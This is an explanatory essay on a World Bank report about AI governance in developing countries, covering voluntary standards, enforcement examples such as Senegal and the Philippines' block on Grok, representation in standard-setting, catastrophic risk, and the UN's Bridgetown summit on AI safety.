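Organizations have published or are developing more than 800 voluntary standards related to AI, and a regulator with a handful of staff would struggle to choose among them. Some of the best known, such as ISO/IEC 42001, cover how a company manages AI risks. A certificate shows that the company has a process for managing those risks, but it does not guarantee that the company's chatbot gives safe answers.

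Governments can give such standards some force without writing every technical detail into law. In Texas and Colorado, for example, companies can defend themselves against liability by showing that they follow a federal risk framework. A developing country could do the same, or refuse to buy AI from companies that don't meet a chosen standard.

The report's overview puts voluntary standards first, while the cycle in chapter 9 begins with a review of a country's existing laws. Chapter 9's order is better for a poor country because a law gives the regulator some power over a company that ignores a voluntary standard.

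#### Senegal and the Philippines

In 2023, a company asked Senegal's data protection commission for permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The commission refused because of the risks to privacy, before the company could use the system, and later issued a directive limiting the use of biometric data in workplaces. It was able to act without waiting for an AI law.

In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, because it had already been associated with sexually explicit content made without people's consent. The government lifted the block five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. A voluntary standard would have had little effect if xAI had chosen not to follow it.

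Blocking works best when a company wants to keep its customers. Meta said it might leave Nigeria, a country of more than 200 million people, after a tribunal there upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025. Smaller countries have even less bargaining power. A company without local customers can be even harder to punish. Italy fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data, but hasn't been able to enforce the fine, and the company has yet to delete the data.

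### Who writes the rules

Companies have an interest in weak standards. Christopher Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, has acknowledged that AI companies face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." Daron Acemoglu argues that markets can steer innovation toward harmful kinds of AI. The Bank also cites Michael Veale and colleagues on "ethics washing," in which companies adopt principles but change little in practice.

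The Bank accepts much of this criticism. In Chapter 9, it states that market forces alone will not create trust and calls on governments to write critical standards into law where rights or public safety are at stake. Gill defends the voluntary approach more straightforwardly in his foreword, which recommends industry standards without mentioning these limits.

Voluntary standards also have political support in the United States. In September 2026, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A standard that needs every company's agreement can be only as strict as the least cautious company will accept.

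Poor countries have little say in international AI standards. Only a third of the members of the main committee are from developing countries, and even they may not participate fully, because sending engineers to years of meetings costs much more than joining. Their absence can affect what the standards cover. If nobody drafting a safety test speaks Amharic, for instance, the test may never check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in that language.

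Developing countries are also underrepresented in political agreements on AI. The Bank cites a United Nations (UN) analysis of seven international AI initiatives, which found that 118 countries had joined none, 92 of them in Africa or the Asia-Pacific region. Only seven countries, all high-income, had joined every initiative. The analysis dates from 2024 and excludes regional and UN agreements, so it understates developing countries' participation. In April 2025, for example, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali.

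#### Laws without enforcement

New laws won't help much if countries don't enforce the ones they have. The Bank assessed data protection in 53 economies and found that every income group, including high-income countries, fell short of the minimum needed for implementation and enforcement. In low-income countries, the first problem is often a lack of money. The Bank suggests multiyear budgets, which would make it harder for a minister to punish a regulator by cutting its funds. It also suggests a shared team of AI experts, so that the health, finance and competition authorities don't each have to hire their own.

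Another suggestion is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time. Officials can learn how the product works while the company learns what the rules require. But sandboxes for financial technology have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each, and they take staff away from ordinary supervision. A regulator that can't yet answer complaints should probably become able to do so before it sets up a sandbox.

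Governments can also accidentally give up regulatory powers when they sign digital trade agreements, which increasingly restrict demands for source code and algorithms. Without an exception for law enforcement, a country may be unable to inspect a system it suspects of discrimination.

### Should developing countries ignore catastrophic risk?

At the end of his foreword, Gill advises poorer countries to let richer ones "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity" and to worry more about being late to another technological revolution.

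There is a reasonable case for developing countries to focus on AI's present harms rather than the risk of human extinction. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and a ministry in Malawi can't inspect them or make their developers slow down. Officials who spend their time on extinction have less time for the fraud and hacking that already hurt people. Fear of a distant disaster could also lead a government to delay useful tools, such as a monsoon forecast, that add nothing to the danger.

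An AI catastrophe wouldn't stay in the country that caused it. If AI helped someone create a dangerous virus or disable software that banks everywhere use, countries with few doctors and few security experts might suffer most. These countries have reason to want international rules because they don't control the developers and have no other protection.

Uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, as the Bank itself argues in chapter 9. It recommends a precautionary approach, with safeguards in place before serious harm occurs, and cites a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that it may be too late to act by the time clear evidence emerges. It also urges developing countries to join the talks while others are still writing the rules. If Gill means only that fear of extinction shouldn't stop poor countries from using AI, his advice is compatible with this. Leaving the subject to rich countries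 would let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

#### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He was speaking at a summit in Bridgetown held by the UN and Barbados. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

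The next day, he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Most countries don't build airliners and couldn't test one, but they can refuse to let a plane land without a recognized safety certificate. A trusted international test for frontier models would let a small regulator in a poor country make a similar demand without doing the testing itself.

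Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, treated safety and access as parts of the same problem. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports her view that a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. She said participants had urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give more countries basic computing power. Control of frontier models had rich-country backing too. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a call for it from the Finnish president and Norwegian prime minister.

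Concern about AI extends to developing countries. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Only about a third of the UN's 193 members are high-income, so even if the leaders of all those countries raised concerns, about half of the 135 must have come from developing countries. Their concerns may have been about risks other than extinction. The Kigali declaration, for instance, emphasizes human dignity, rights and the environment. In a 2024 declaration, 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries promised ethical and inclusive use of AI.

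Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries could easily pass a resolution asking for common safety tests. They couldn't force the United States or China to comply, and without those two countries the tests would miss most frontier developers. Votes are still useful for deciding what international talks cover, such as whether tests include African languages or whether poor countries get reports of dangerous incidents. Several countries could share one team of negotiators, which would cost far less than each setting up its own AI safety institute.

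The timetable is ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
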